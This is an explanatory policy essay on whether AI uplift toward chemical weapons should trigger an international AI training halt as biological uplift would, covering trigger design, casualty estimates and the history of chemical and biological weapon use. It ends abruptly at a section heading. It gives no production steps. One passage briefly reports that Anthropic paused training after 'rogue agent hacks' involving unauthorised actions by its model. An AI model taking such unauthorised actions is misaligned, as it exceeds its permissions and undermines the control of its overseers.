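# Should AI help with chemical weapons trigger an international training halt, as help with biological weapons would?

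## What would it mean to halt AI training over help with weapons?

In an international halt on AI training, several states would agree to stop companies and laboratories on their territory from training more capable AI models. No such agreement exists, but people have proposed several versions, and a recurring concern in the debate is that a model could help somebody build a weapon of mass destruction. Many texts group chemical and biological weapons together, or use the abbreviation CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). This grouping leaves open whether help with a chemical weapon warrants the same response as help with a biological one.

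Developers make a model by training it, which means using a very large set of computers to adjust the model's internal numbers, over weeks or months, until it performs well. A halt on training prevents later models but does not affect the model that caused the alarm, which anyone with a copy can keep running. So the argument for a halt always depends partly on predictions that the next models would be much more dangerous than the present one and that governments and companies would use the time gained.

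### The two kinds of weapon

A chemical weapon is a chemical that someone uses intentionally to kill or harm through its toxic properties, according to *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2024), a policy brief for the non-profit Future of Life Institute. The definition also covers munitions and devices designed to spread the chemical. Nerve agents, blister agents and choking agents are familiar examples, but an ordinary industrial chemical also qualifies if somebody releases it to hurt people. The poison does not multiply, so an attacker who wants more victims needs more of it or more people within its reach, and the harm stops spreading once the substance has dispersed or broken down.

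A biological weapon harms people through a living organism, a virus, or a toxin, which is a poison that an organism makes. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons both cover toxins. Smallpox spreads from person to person, so people who were nowhere near the attack can fall ill weeks later, and the number of victims can keep growing. Anthrax does not normally spread between people, so an attack with it harms those who come into contact with the bacteria the attacker released. In that respect, an anthrax attack is closer to a chemical attack than to a smallpox attack. The distinction between chemical and biological weapons may therefore not be the one that matters most for a halt.

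### What counts as help

Specialists call this help "uplift", meaning how much further a person can get towards a weapon with an AI model than without it. A model that recites a page of a public textbook may produce alarming text, but it gives no uplift to someone who could have opened the textbook.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by researchers at Amazon, turns the comparison into an experiment. As a baseline, one group of volunteers planned an attack on paper using only public tools, chiefly an ordinary search engine. A second group planned with the model from the start. A third planned without the model on one day and revised the plan with it the next, because a model might be poor at writing plans but good at repairing them, or the reverse. Experts then graded the plans without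 knowing which group had written them, and uplift is the difference between the grades. The experiment measures the quality of the plans, not the ability to carry them out.

The baseline can also change. If anyone can download last year's models for free, those models arguably count as public tools, and a new model that is no better adds little, however capable it looks on its own.

Novice uplift is help for people with basic technical training, such as a science degree. For example, a biology graduate might fail at a routine laboratory technique, and a model might diagnose the problem as an experienced supervisor would. Gupta and colleagues set the level a little lower for chemistry and biology, requiring volunteers to have taken at least one college course in the field but not completed a degree in it.

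Expert uplift is help for trained specialists or well-funded teams, usually to develop new or worse weapons. For example, a state laboratory might ask a model for unknown toxic compounds and get in a day a list that its chemists would have needed years to draw up. Chaudhry and Klein describe a similar case, in which a Swiss government institute asked a toxicology company to look into the misuse of drug-discovery software. The software generated thousands of candidate chemical weapons, most of them on no government's watch-list, though these were only computer predictions and would still have to be turned into weapons.

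Novice uplift increases the number of people who could attempt an attack, while expert uplift extends what a few already capable groups can achieve. Even a careful test on undergraduates gives almost no evidence of how much AI would help a state weapons programme.

### The four parts of a halt trigger

A halt trigger is a stated finding about an AI model that, once someone makes it, obliges the parties to an agreement to stop training more capable models. Here is an invented one: *if a model enables a person with a science degree to produce and release a chemical or biological weapon able to kill 100 people, the parties stop training any model more capable than that one.*

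That sentence contains four separate choices.

- **The capability found.** The clause requires help with the whole path from production to release. A more cautious drafter could make help with a single difficult step enough, and the halt would then come earlier.
- **The actor helped.** The clause concerns novices. A model that was useless to a graduate but of great value to a professional weapons team would not meet it.
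- **The severity floor.** This is the number of deaths, or the amount of damage, that an attack must be able to cause before the rule applies. The clause puts it at 100 deaths. Gupta and colleagues use 100 casualties, which is easier to reach if casualties include the injured.
- **The response.** The clause stops training. The same finding could just as well lead to filters on the model and nothing more.

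The parts of the clause also affect each other. Raising the minimum death toll from 100 to 100,000 would leave the word "chemical" in the clause, but the word would have an effect only if a chemical attack could kill that many people.

A demand for "the same trigger" for both weapons is therefore hard to assess until one knows which part should be the same. It could be the capability wording, so that one sentence describes the forbidden help for both. It could be the floor, so that the minimum deadliness of an attack is the same for both. Or it could be the response, so that a chemical finding stops training just as a biological finding does. Under a *bundled trigger*, uplift towards either weapon can set off the same response. *Separate triggers* set different capability levels, floors or responses for the two.

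People who seem to disagree about covering chemical weapons in a halt agreement may be talking about different parts of it. Suppose a disarmament lawyer insists that the agreement name chemical weapons, because leaving them out would look like indifference to poison gas, while an industry minister insists that help with a chemical weapon must never stop AI training across the world. The lawyer wants common wording and the minister objects to a common response, so both could sign an agreement that tests for the two weapons in the same words but requires safeguards after a chemical finding and a halt after a biological one. A third negotiator might propose a single minimum of 10,000 deaths for both weapons and call it equal treatment. The wording would be equal, but if chemical attacks rarely kill that many people, the minimum would implicitly exclude most of them.

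The published work is similarly loose. Gupta and colleagues apply one floor to all four CBRN categories and grade chemical and biological plans on the same scales, but their findings inform decisions about how to release a model, and they propose no halt. Chaudhry and Klein discuss chemical and biological weapons together and ask the US government for mandatory testing, restrictions on publishing dangerous models and a register of large training runs. Neither work supports a shared halt trigger, because both concern milder responses.

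### Safeguards, company pauses and binding halts

The mildest response is to let training continue and put safeguards on the released model. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, describes its policy as a set of commitments to apply stricter protections if a model exceeds a certain capability level. For chemical and biological misuse, these protections include classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic switched on the stricter protections in May 2025, reports that the burden on its operations was reasonable, and continued to develop new models.

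A company can also pause its own training, as Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, both did in 2026. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July, one of which involved unauthorised actions by its model Claude Mythos 5. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost", according to its *People must remain in control of the future*. Anthropic then delayed the first large stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the decision, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on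 AI* (2026). Neither company gave a finding about chemical or biological weapons as its reason in any of these cases. The cases show that a leading developer can stop for weeks and survive, but they show little about what a weapons finding would lead to.

If a company pauses alone, its competitors keep going. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) outlines a way for companies to pause together. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and any developer whose model failed would pause certain research. Other developers would learn of the failure and pause related work too, and all of them would resume only after meeting set safety thresholds. This scheme already includes a trigger and a collective response, but among companies rather than countries.

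A halt that binds several states goes further. It would be an obligation between governments, and it would cover companies that never volunteered. For example, one proposed pause, as summarized by Fudan University, would require frontier laboratories in several countries to suspend work at the same time, under the same terms, with effective verification. Verification would let each state check that the others had really stopped, which a joint announcement alone would not.

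As of early December 2026, this third response is only a proposal, and its supporters do not all want the same thing. In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or at least slow the development of new frontier models, though its main concern was AI that improves itself, not weapons (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By November, Amodei (2026) was calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and arguing for a slower pace under legislation. One of his five principles still comes close to a halt trigger, since it would let regulators block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds if their safeguards do not match, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. A national law of that kind could stop training in one country but leave every other country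 free to continue. OpenAI also wants developers to prove their safeguards before they pass successive thresholds, but names no body to enforce this.

None of the recent government agreements on AI halts training. Six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, but its commitments are voluntary, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), which also describes Team Human, a new public campaign that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. In November, Canada, France and a handful of other states joined AI companies in a "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies accepted some independent testing and agreed to shut systems down when things go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, but the United States and China had not signed. Global News' *Canada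 joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* describes the text as non-binding.

Britain hopes to do more in 2027, when it leads the G20 group of large economies. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a "Manchester compact" on AI in November of that year. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists the four safeguards he has proposed, which are human control, openness about risks, independent assessment and public benefit. They do not include a stop to training. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. A halt without the United States would not cover many of the companies it is meant to stop.

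### Two worries about adding chemical weapons

Suppose a draft agreement would halt AI training if a model can help with biological weapons, and someone proposes adding chemical weapons to the same trigger. The halt might then be triggered too easily, because a model could meet the condition through chemistry alone. If the attacks in those cases would kill dozens or hundreds of people, the parties would be stopping a technology with large medical and economic uses over a harm that narrower measures might contain. Governments that foresee this may refuse to sign. They may also sign and then be very reluctant to find that any model meets the condition, which is arguably worse because it would weaken the halt for biological weapons too.

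The other worry is that including chemical weapons would make it harder to persuade states to agree to a halt in the first place. A halt asks states to give up a great deal, so its supporters need a reason that a sceptical finance minister will accept. The threat of a deliberately started pandemic is such a reason. If the proposal also covered chemical weapons, opponents could focus the debate on that less frightening threat and point out that the world has lived with poison gas for a century. A high severity floor would calm the fear of needless halts, but it would help less with this worry because people could still argue over the word "chemical" in the text.

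Anthropic's experience suggests that persuading others depends heavily on the quality of the evidence. The company had hoped to use its capability thresholds as occasions to press other companies and governments to act. But its models came close to some thresholds and nobody could show that they had passed them, and Anthropic concedes that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case" for joint action. Its main example is biological, so the difficulty arises even where the possible harm is greatest, and leaving chemical weapons out of the trigger for a halt would not remove it. Adding them could make matters worse if chemical findings turn out equally unclear, but could help a little if tests of how much AI helps with chemical weapons give clearer answers.

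## How many people could a chemical attack kill, and how many a biological one?

Both worries about adding chemical weapons to a halt trigger rest on the assumption that a chemical attack would kill dozens or hundreds of people, while a biological one could kill millions. This is roughly true if the biological weapon is a contagious disease, which is what most people picture. It is less accurate for anthrax, and it underestimates how many people an air force could kill with nerve gas.

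### The ceiling on a chemical attack

A poison does not multiply, so it can kill at most as many people as the number of fatal doses in it. The maximum number of deaths therefore rises in proportion to the amount released. If one barrel holds 1,000 fatal doses, an attacker who wants to kill 20,000 people needs at least twenty barrels.

Real attacks fall far short of that maximum because most of the poison never reaches anybody. *Farewell to WMD* (Enemark, 2011), a critique of the phrase "weapons of mass destruction", describes how heat can break a chemical agent down, wind can dilute it and rain can wash it away. Governments can hand out protective gear, and a chemical cloud spreads slowly, which gives people some time to get out of its way. By Enemark's figures, armies in the First World War used on average more than a ton of gas for each person it killed.

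The largest acute chemical disaster on record was an accident at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. On the night of 2 December 1984, the plant leaked a highly toxic industrial gas that reached more than 500,000 people. The official count of immediate deaths was 2,259, a later count was 3,787, and some claims exceed 16,000. A 2006 Indian government affidavit put the number of injured at about 558,000. If 500,000 people were exposed, the later count implies that about 0.8% of them died, and the highest claims imply about 3%.

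The Bhopal leak released an industrial quantity of gas into a crowded city, at night and without warning, and few terrorist groups could arrange all of that. A deliberate release might still kill more people, since nobody designed the Bhopal leak to kill. A fair working upper limit for a single release by a group without state backing therefore seems to be thousands of deaths, or at the very worst the low tens of thousands.

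A state could kill more people. *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress, includes an estimate that a military air raid with nerve agent could kill about 125,000 unprotected people in a densely populated city under ideal conditions for the attacker. That is what a country with bombers and a chemical weapons industry might do, and a science graduate with an AI model could do far less. The size of the chemical threat therefore depends heavily on the attacker, and a trigger written for novices would address the lower end of it.

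### How a contagious disease grows

With a contagious agent, the attacker supplies only the first infections. Further spread depends mainly on the basic reproduction number (R0). *Confinement tonicity on epidemic spreading*, a paper on epidemic models, defines R0 as the average number of people one infected person infects when everybody else can still catch the disease. If R0 is 2, one case leads to two, then four, and the tenth round of infection produces 1,024 new cases. If R0 is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out.

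Growth slows as the disease runs out of people to infect. A standard equation gives the share of the population, z, that has caught the disease by the time the outbreak ends:

z = 1 − exp(−R0·z)

*Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* sets out the reasoning behind it for a large population of size N, in which everyone mixes evenly and is equally easy to infect.

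1. By the end, z·N people have caught the disease.
2. Each of them passes on the infection R0 times on average, counting the times it lands on somebody who has already had it. That makes R0·z·N transmissions.
3. Spread over N people, this comes to R0·z transmissions per person.
4. If transmissions strike at random, the chance that a given person receives none is exp(−R0·z).
5. The people who receive none are the ones who never fall ill, so exp(−R0·z) equals 1 − z.

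Because z appears on both sides of the equation, we solve it by making a guess and repeatedly correcting it. With R0 = 2 and a first guess that everyone falls ill (z = 1), the right-hand side gives 0.86. Putting that back in gives 0.82, then 0.81, and the values settle at about 0.80. In a world of 8 billion people, roughly 6.4 billion would catch the disease. If it killed 1% of them, about 64 million people would die.

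The equation does not include the number of people the attacker first infects. Ten first cases and a thousand lead to almost the same final toll, although an outbreak that starts with only one or two might die out by chance. This is the main difference from a chemical attack, in which the attacker has to supply every fatal dose. The outbreak's speed does not affect its final size either. *Optimal but unequitable prophylactic distribution of vaccine* derives the same result from each person's total risk over the whole epidemic, so a slow disease and a fast one with the same R0 infect the same share of people.

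Once a disease is spreading well, deaths rise less than proportionally with R0. Going from 2 to 3 raises the infected share from 80% to 94%, and the deaths in the example from 64 million to about 75 million. Doubling the fatality rate doubles the deaths. The biggest change comes at R0 = 1. Below 1, an outbreak dies out, and the total number of cases is about the number of first cases divided by (1 − R0). A disease with an R0 of 0.5 would turn 100 first cases into about 200. The death toll from a germ that passes between people only occasionally is therefore limited, as it is with a poison, though the limit is somewhat higher.

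### What the equation leaves out

The example assumes that nobody is immune at the start, nobody changes their habits and nobody develops a vaccine.

Immunity can stop an outbreak altogether if enough people have it beforehand. *Dynamic properties of Kermack-McKendrick-like models* derives the required share as 1 − 1/R0, which is half the population when R0 is 2. Smallpox killed an estimated five to eight million Aztecs, a population with no history of the disease, in 1519 and 1520, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. It might also be the case that very few people are immune to a newly engineered pathogen.

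Changes in behaviour usually reduce infections, though not always by much. In the simulations in *A simple model for behaviour change in epidemics*, they usually left more people uninfected than the plain equation predicts. In one simulation, an outbreak with an R0 of 1.44 ended as if its R0 had been 1.405, which by the equation lowers the infected share from about 54% to about 52%. The model allowed only a mild response, and closing schools and borders for months would reduce infections a good deal more.

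Vaccines, drugs and quarantine reduce the toll further. But the example also leaves out factors that would raise it. When hospitals fill up, for instance, people die whom doctors could otherwise have saved, and the fatality rate rises above the one assumed here.

COVID-19 gives a rough idea of how far off the simple calculation is. Early estimates put its R0 between 2 and 3 and its fatality rate at or somewhat below 1%, close to the values in the worked example. Governments have reported about 7 million deaths. Estimates based on excess deaths (those above what would be expected in normal years) run from about 15 million for 2020 and 2021 alone to nearly 30 million for the whole pandemic, or roughly a quarter to a half of the calculated 64 million. The toll was lower partly because the world has many young people, whom the disease rarely killed, and partly because of lockdowns and vaccines.

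Estimates of deaths in the 1918 influenza pandemic range from about 17 million to 100 million, and the figure most often quoted is 50 million. The world then had fewer than 2 billion people, and the same share of today's population would be more than 200 million. Neither pandemic was an attack, so they show how many people a contagious disease can kill without anyone trying to make it worse. Even the lowest estimate for either is hundreds of times the highest claimed death toll for Bhopal.

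### The 1993 comparison of sarin, anthrax and nuclear weapons

The best-known comparison of the two kinds of weapon is also in the Office of Technology Assessment's report. Its analysts calculated the deaths from single attacks on a city with 3,000 to 10,000 unprotected people per square kilometre. They used sarin, a nerve agent, as the chemical weapon and anthrax as the biological one. They considered a smaller attack and a larger one, and calculated the larger one for three kinds of weather.

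| Attack | Deaths from sarin | Deaths from anthrax |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller attack, middling weather | 60–200 | 30,000–100,000 |
| Larger attack, weather bad for the attacker | 300–700 | 130,000–460,000 |
| Larger attack, middling weather | 400–800 | 420,000–1,400,000 |
| Larger attack, weather ideal for the attacker | 3,000–8,000 | 1,000,000–3,000,000 |

For comparison, they put the deaths from a Hiroshima-sized atomic bomb at 23,000 to 80,000, and from a one-megaton hydrogen bomb at 570,000 to 1.9 million. The range within each entry comes almost entirely from the assumed population density. Weather changes the sarin figures by a further factor of about ten.

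On these numbers, anthrax kills several hundred times as many people as sarin, and sometimes more than a thousand times. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that biological weapons could in principle kill more people per pound than nuclear weapons, if an attacker spread them efficiently among unprotected people. It noted that warning and civil defence help far more against chemical and biological weapons than against nuclear ones. It expected chemical weapons to kill fewer well-protected people than ordinary explosives would.

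Enemark's main objection is that the figures are not based on data from real attacks. The Office of Technology Assessment itself described them as rough estimates based on "somewhat arbitrary assumptions", and he complains that people who quote the numbers usually drop that warning. Wilson, for example, does so in *Biological Terrorism* when repeating the range of 130,000 to 3 million deaths. Enemark also suggests that the analysts more or less made the numbers up, which seems too harsh. They used a model of how a cloud drifts and settles, and they published their assumptions about the population, but they could not check the model against an actual attack on a city.

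The nearest thing to a check is a 1979 accident in which anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility and killed around 70 people. One leak of unknown size cannot refute an estimate for a deliberate attack, but it shows that anthrax in the air near a populated place can kill dozens rather than hundreds of thousands. An older estimate, made by the World Health Organization in 1970, is also lower. According to Enemark, it put the toll of an anthrax attack on a city of five million people at 100,000 deaths without treatment. Politicians have made much more extreme claims. In 1997, the US defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a small bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half of Washington. Government experts later found that he had exaggerated by a factor of 100, the Los Angeles Times (2000) reported.

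The sarin figures have a different problem, which is that the lethal area and the death toll don't match. Brookings' *Comparing Lethal Areas of Chemical, Biological, and Nuclear Weapons* (2016), a one-page copy of the middling-weather case, gives sarin a lethal area of 0.8 square kilometres and 400 to 800 deaths. At the stated density, 2,400 to 8,000 people would be in that area. Multiplying area by density does give the listed death tolls for anthrax and both bombs, so either sarin's area is too large or its death toll is too low. If the area is right, anthrax kills about 175 times as many people as sarin in that case, instead of more than 1,000 times as many. And if the same error affects the figures for the deadliest weather, the worst sarin attack would kill tens of thousands of people rather than 3,000 to 8,000.

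A gap of 175 to 1 is still enormous, so the ranking of the two weapons doesn't change. But the sarin figures may be several times too low, which matters for any rule based on a particular death toll.

### Anthrax, and several chemical attacks at once

The amount of agent released limits the deaths from some biological attacks, as it does with chemical ones. Anthrax, for example, does not normally spread between people, so its R0 is practically zero. Doctors can also treat it with antibiotics if they recognise it in time.

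It would still be a mistake to treat anthrax like a chemical weapon. It could kill many more people, because a tiny amount of the bacteria can be lethal. Even if the 1993 figures are ten times too high, the larger attack would kill 13,000 people in the weather worst for the attacker and up to 300,000 in the best. A halt triggered only by help with contagious weapons would leave out anthrax, which might kill 100,000 people. Extending it to all biological weapons would bring in some that cannot start a pandemic, including toxins, which do not reproduce.

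A group might also carry out chemical attacks in ten places on one day. If each killed 1,000 people, 10,000 would die, making it one of the worst terrorist attacks in history. But the deaths grow only in proportion to the number of attacks, and the attackers have to make, store and move ten times as much material, with more people involved who might talk or make mistakes. If later attacks come after the first has made the news, people will already be on their guard. Reaching the 64 million deaths of the worked example would take about 4,000 disasters as deadly as the highest claims for Bhopal, or about 17,000 using the count of 3,787 deaths there.

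Conventional weapons can kill as many people as a chemical attack. Enemark points out that a single night of firebombing killed an estimated 100,000 people in Tokyo in March 1945, and he argues that the Office of Technology Assessment had little reason to include chemical weapons in a report on mass destruction that left explosives out. If the reason for halting AI training is the number of people a weapon can kill, then help with a chemical attack looks much like help with a very large bombing, and hardly anyone has proposed a halt for that. Supporters of the same trigger for chemical and biological weapons would need some other reason, such as people's special revulsion towards poison gas or the ease with which a small group might use it.

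### Would an engineered pathogen spread as feared?

The case so far for treating contagious agents as a separate class rests on natural diseases. It is much less certain that somebody could deliberately make or release an agent that spreads as well, and sceptics give several reasons for doubt.

Milton Leitenberg, a scholar of biological weapons at the University of Maryland, wrote that officials and commentators had "systematically and deliberately exaggerated" the risk of bioterrorism, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* (2006) recounts. He also criticised government exercises because he thought their damage estimates reflected only the most extreme and least likely outcomes, according to a review in Issues in Science and Technology. One US exercise of that period simulated a release of pneumonic plague in Denver, and Wilson reports that it ended with at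 least 3,700 cases and an estimated 950 deaths within a week. That toll is smaller than Bhopal's. Such a scenario is frightening mainly because of what might happen in the following weeks, but estimates of that depend on guesses about quarantine and treatment.

Cirincione (2005), in *The End of "WMD"*, argues that biological agents are very hard to turn into effective weapons and that prompt inoculation and quarantine could limit the number of victims. The first point applies best to agents like anthrax, where the attacker has to expose every victim, because a contagious disease can spread from the first victims to others. Prompt inoculation requires a vaccine that already exists. The first COVID-19 vaccines were developed unusually fast, arriving about a year after the outbreak began, but millions of people had still died by the middle of 2021.

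Another doubt is biological. The diseases that kill the largest share of their victims often spread poorly, because someone dying in bed meets fewer people than someone with a cough. Global Challenges Foundation's *Biological and chemical warfare* (2023) says technology could break this link and produce an agent that is both highly lethal and highly infectious. Smallpox offers some support for that view, since it killed roughly three in ten of the people it infected and still spread for centuries. But even if such an agent becomes possible, nobody can be sure how well a new pathogen spreads among people until it is spreading among them, and a design that looked dangerous on paper might have an R0 below 1.

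Other sceptics dispute the probabilities. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, argues that leading estimates of the chance of an existential biological catastrophe by 2100, which range from 1% to 3.3%, are too high. An existential catastrophe is one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Toby Ord, the philosopher Thorstad criticises, reasons that as biotechnology becomes easier to use, many times more people will be able to misuse it, and they are more likely to include one of the very few who want to kill everybody.

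*What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a 2022 forecasting tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction). Both groups rated biological risk as less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or human extinction. These results call for caution because the tournament took place before current AI models existed, and because it counted an event as a catastrophe only if at least a tenth of humanity died, or about 800 million people. The 64 million deaths in the worked example would fall far short of that, as would every estimate of deaths from COVID-19 or the 1918 flu. One could therefore agree with the forecasters, and with Thorstad, and still think that a deliberate pandemic on the scale of 1918 is a serious possibility.

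The sceptics are probably right that most attempts to start a pandemic would fail, but the average death toll depends on how rarely one succeeds. If 99 out of 100 attempts killed nobody and one killed 64 million people, the average would be 640,000 deaths per attempt, about five times the estimate for the military nerve-agent raid. The one-in-a-hundred figure is invented, and at one in 10,000 the average would be 6,400, which is in the range of the claims for Bhopal. The case for singling out contagious agents therefore depends on a probability that nobody can currently measure. Transformer comes to a similar view, since attacks on the feared scale have never happened and informed people still disagree about how worried to be.

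### Chemical weapons as a global catastrophic risk

People who study risks to the whole of humanity say little about how many people chemical weapons could kill. They call the biological danger "global catastrophic biological risks", but no chemical counterpart of that phrase is in common use. *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, a profile of the problem by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that these risks may make up a significant share of all global catastrophic risk, though it acknowledges that much about them remains unclear.

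Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) covers chemical weapons in a chapter by Wilfred Wan of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. He discusses them together with biological weapons and gives no estimate of deaths for either. He worries that the bans on both are weakening. Government and opposition forces used chemical weapons repeatedly in the Syrian civil war, and international bodies could not hold those responsible to account in good time. Kane, in *Biological and chemical warfare*, also worries that a weakening consensus could lead to "devastating use of more advanced chemical weapons in a large-scale conflict".

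Both writers are thinking of states at war, with stockpiles and the means to deliver them over months or years. Many small attacks, none able to spread by itself, could add up to a very large number of deaths in such a war, so it would be wrong to dismiss the danger. But the danger they describe comes from governments, and it gets worse as rules weaken. An AI model that teaches a student chemistry doesn't contribute to it, while one that helped a state develop new agents would come closer to what Kane fears.

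The nearest chemical equivalent to a pandemic would be a pollutant that lasted for years, spread around the world and did harm too slowly for people to notice. Such a pollutant seems unlikely to cause a global catastrophe as long as technology keeps improving. It would also be far more likely to come from decades of industrial production than from an attack, so a rule about AI help with chemical weapons would do little to prevent it.

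## Who has used chemical and biological weapons, and why so rarely outside states?

States have caused nearly all deaths from chemical and biological weapons. Terrorists and criminals have tried to use them hundreds of times since 1990, but most of their attacks killed nobody. The reasons they have killed so many fewer people than states matter for a halt trigger, because AI might remove some of those reasons but not others.

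### Use by states

The First World War is still the largest case of chemical warfare. Germany released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, the other powers soon followed, and by 1918 gas had killed roughly 90,000 soldiers and injured more than a million. The death toll is uncertain, partly because Russian records were poor, but on any estimate gas caused only about 1% of the war's military deaths.

Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops for much of the war of 1980–88. Estimates of the number of Iranians killed by these weapons range from about 5,000 to 20,000, and tens of thousands of survivors have lived with damaged lungs, eyes or skin. In March 1988, Iraqi aircraft bombed the Kurdish town of Halabja with chemical weapons and killed between 3,200 and 5,000 people, mostly civilians. No other chemical attack on civilians has killed as many in a day. Killing that many people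 took a government with an air force and several years of experience using chemical weapons. The death toll is close to the official counts for the Bhopal accident.

In August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a suburban area outside Damascus. Estimates of the dead range from about 300 to more than 1,400, the US government's figure. Western governments blamed the Syrian government, which denied it but agreed within weeks to give up its chemical weapons. The attacks continued. Sarin killed about 90 people at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and chlorine killed 43 at Douma in 2018, and international investigators held the Syrian government responsible for both.

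Governments have also used nerve agents to assassinate individuals. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Rethinking Bio-Chemical Dangers* describes how Russia developed a new family of these agents, called Novichok, in the late 1980s and early 1990s, from chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention did not control. This was decades before AI could help chemists design such weapons. In 2018, an attempt to kill a former Russian spy with Novichok in Salisbury, England, failed but led to the death of a local woman.

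There are fewer recorded uses of biological weapons than of chemical ones. Japan used disease as a weapon in China before and during the Second World War, and its army poisoned more than 1,000 village wells to study outbreaks of cholera and typhus, according to Tin, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear*. They say that biological warfare has killed thousands of people in the past hundred years. Some historians put the Chinese deaths alone in the hundreds of thousands, but these are very hard to separate from deaths in natural wartime epidemics. The United States and the Soviet Union later built large biological arsenals, but nobody has shown that either used them in war. Biological weapons are of little use to military commanders because they take days to work and may infect the attacker's own troops.

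Claims about state use are also hard to check. The Global Challenges Foundation cites Russia's allegations about laboratories in Ukraine as an example, and argues that impartial investigation of such claims is more urgent because international agreements lack verification.

### What a state has that a small group lacks

HCSS's *Navigating the CBRN landscape of 2010 and beyond* (2010) found that policymakers in six countries shared the view that states could get these weapons but were restrained from using them, while non-state groups lacked that restraint but could not get the weapons.

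States are better able than other groups to make and use these weapons, partly because of their scale. The armies of the First World War used more than 100,000 tons of gas, which took whole industries to make. A state also has artillery and aircraft to deliver a weapon, and land to test it on. It can employ thousands of chemists, engineers and soldiers, and replace the ones who leave. The Soviet biological programme employed tens of thousands of people.

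States also have legal cover. A defence ministry can order chemicals in bulk and advertise for staff. It may be breaking a treaty and risking sanctions or war, but its own police will not raid the factory, so the programme can continue through years of failure. A secret group has to work in a few rooms with the few people it trusts, and a suspicious neighbour or supplier can end the project by reporting it.

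### Attacks by groups and individuals

Most beliefs about chemical and biological terrorism come from theory or a few famous cases, as Binder and Ackerman (2021) complained in *Pick Your POICN*. The paper introduced a database of 517 events that belongs to START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. START has since published a larger one.

Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, describes the larger database, which covers 593 events from 1990 to 2024, nearly all ideologically motivated. More than half were plots that never got as far as an attack. Of the 284 attacks and attempted attacks, 83.5% involved a chemical agent and 9.9% (28 attacks) a biological one. Every biological attack in the database since 2011 has involved a toxin rather than a living germ. From 1990 to 2024, the agents killed at least 546 people, or about 16 a year worldwide.

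Tin and colleagues used an earlier edition of the same database, up to 2020, and counted 980 deaths. They attributed 965 deaths to events with chemical agents and 19 to events with biological ones. Their total is probably higher because they counted everyone who died in an event, while the 546 died from the agent itself. In Iraq in 2007, for example, insurgents attached chlorine to truck bombs, and the explosions caused most of the deaths.

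Another count, in *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021*, puts the total at only 44 deaths in 353 chemical incidents, but it gives 7 deaths for the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, where other sources give 13. The totals depend on what each researcher includes, but all of them are far smaller than the death toll from state use. Chemical, biological and radiological weapons together made up only 0.2% of the world's terrorist attacks between 1970 and 2019, according to *October 7th 2023 mass casualty incident in southern Israel*.

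By Binder's count, the number of chemical and biological events has generally declined since about 2000, and 2017 was the last year with more than ten. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* argued after the Tokyo attack that the attack had weakened a long-standing psychological taboo, but few people followed the attackers' example. The governments in the HCSS study treated any such incident as catastrophic by nature and did not consider small ones, even though most recorded incidents are small.

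Insurgents are one of two groups of attackers that stand out, since at least 43% of the attacks took place in the middle of an active insurgency. In 2016, 60 rockets carrying mustard gas injured 1,500 people in Kirkuk, Iraq, while Islamic State ruled territory nearby. An insurgent army that holds territory has some of the advantages of a state, including space, workshops and time. Insurgents have shown very little interest in biological weapons, and Binder thinks their limited technical resources are one reason.

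The other group is ordinary criminals. Another START database covers 541 individual attackers and plotters since 1932. Twelve of them, acting alone, each killed five or more people, 203 in total. All twelve had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. People with little training and an available poison have killed about ten times as many victims as the best-known chemical terrorists, who had a laboratory and a trained chemist. This counts against the assumption that lack of knowledge prevents chemical attacks.

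Making nerve agents requires chemicals that governments control. In an opinion article, *The Sarin shortcut*, Jogalekar (2025) says that police have uncovered more than a dozen plots to make the plant toxin ricin, but that there are no publicly documented cases of lone amateurs trying to make sarin. He attributes the lack of sarin cases to the controls on precursors rather than to a lack of chemistry knowledge. Ricin, by contrast, is easy to make but difficult to spread.

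### Salmonella in Oregon and anthrax in the post

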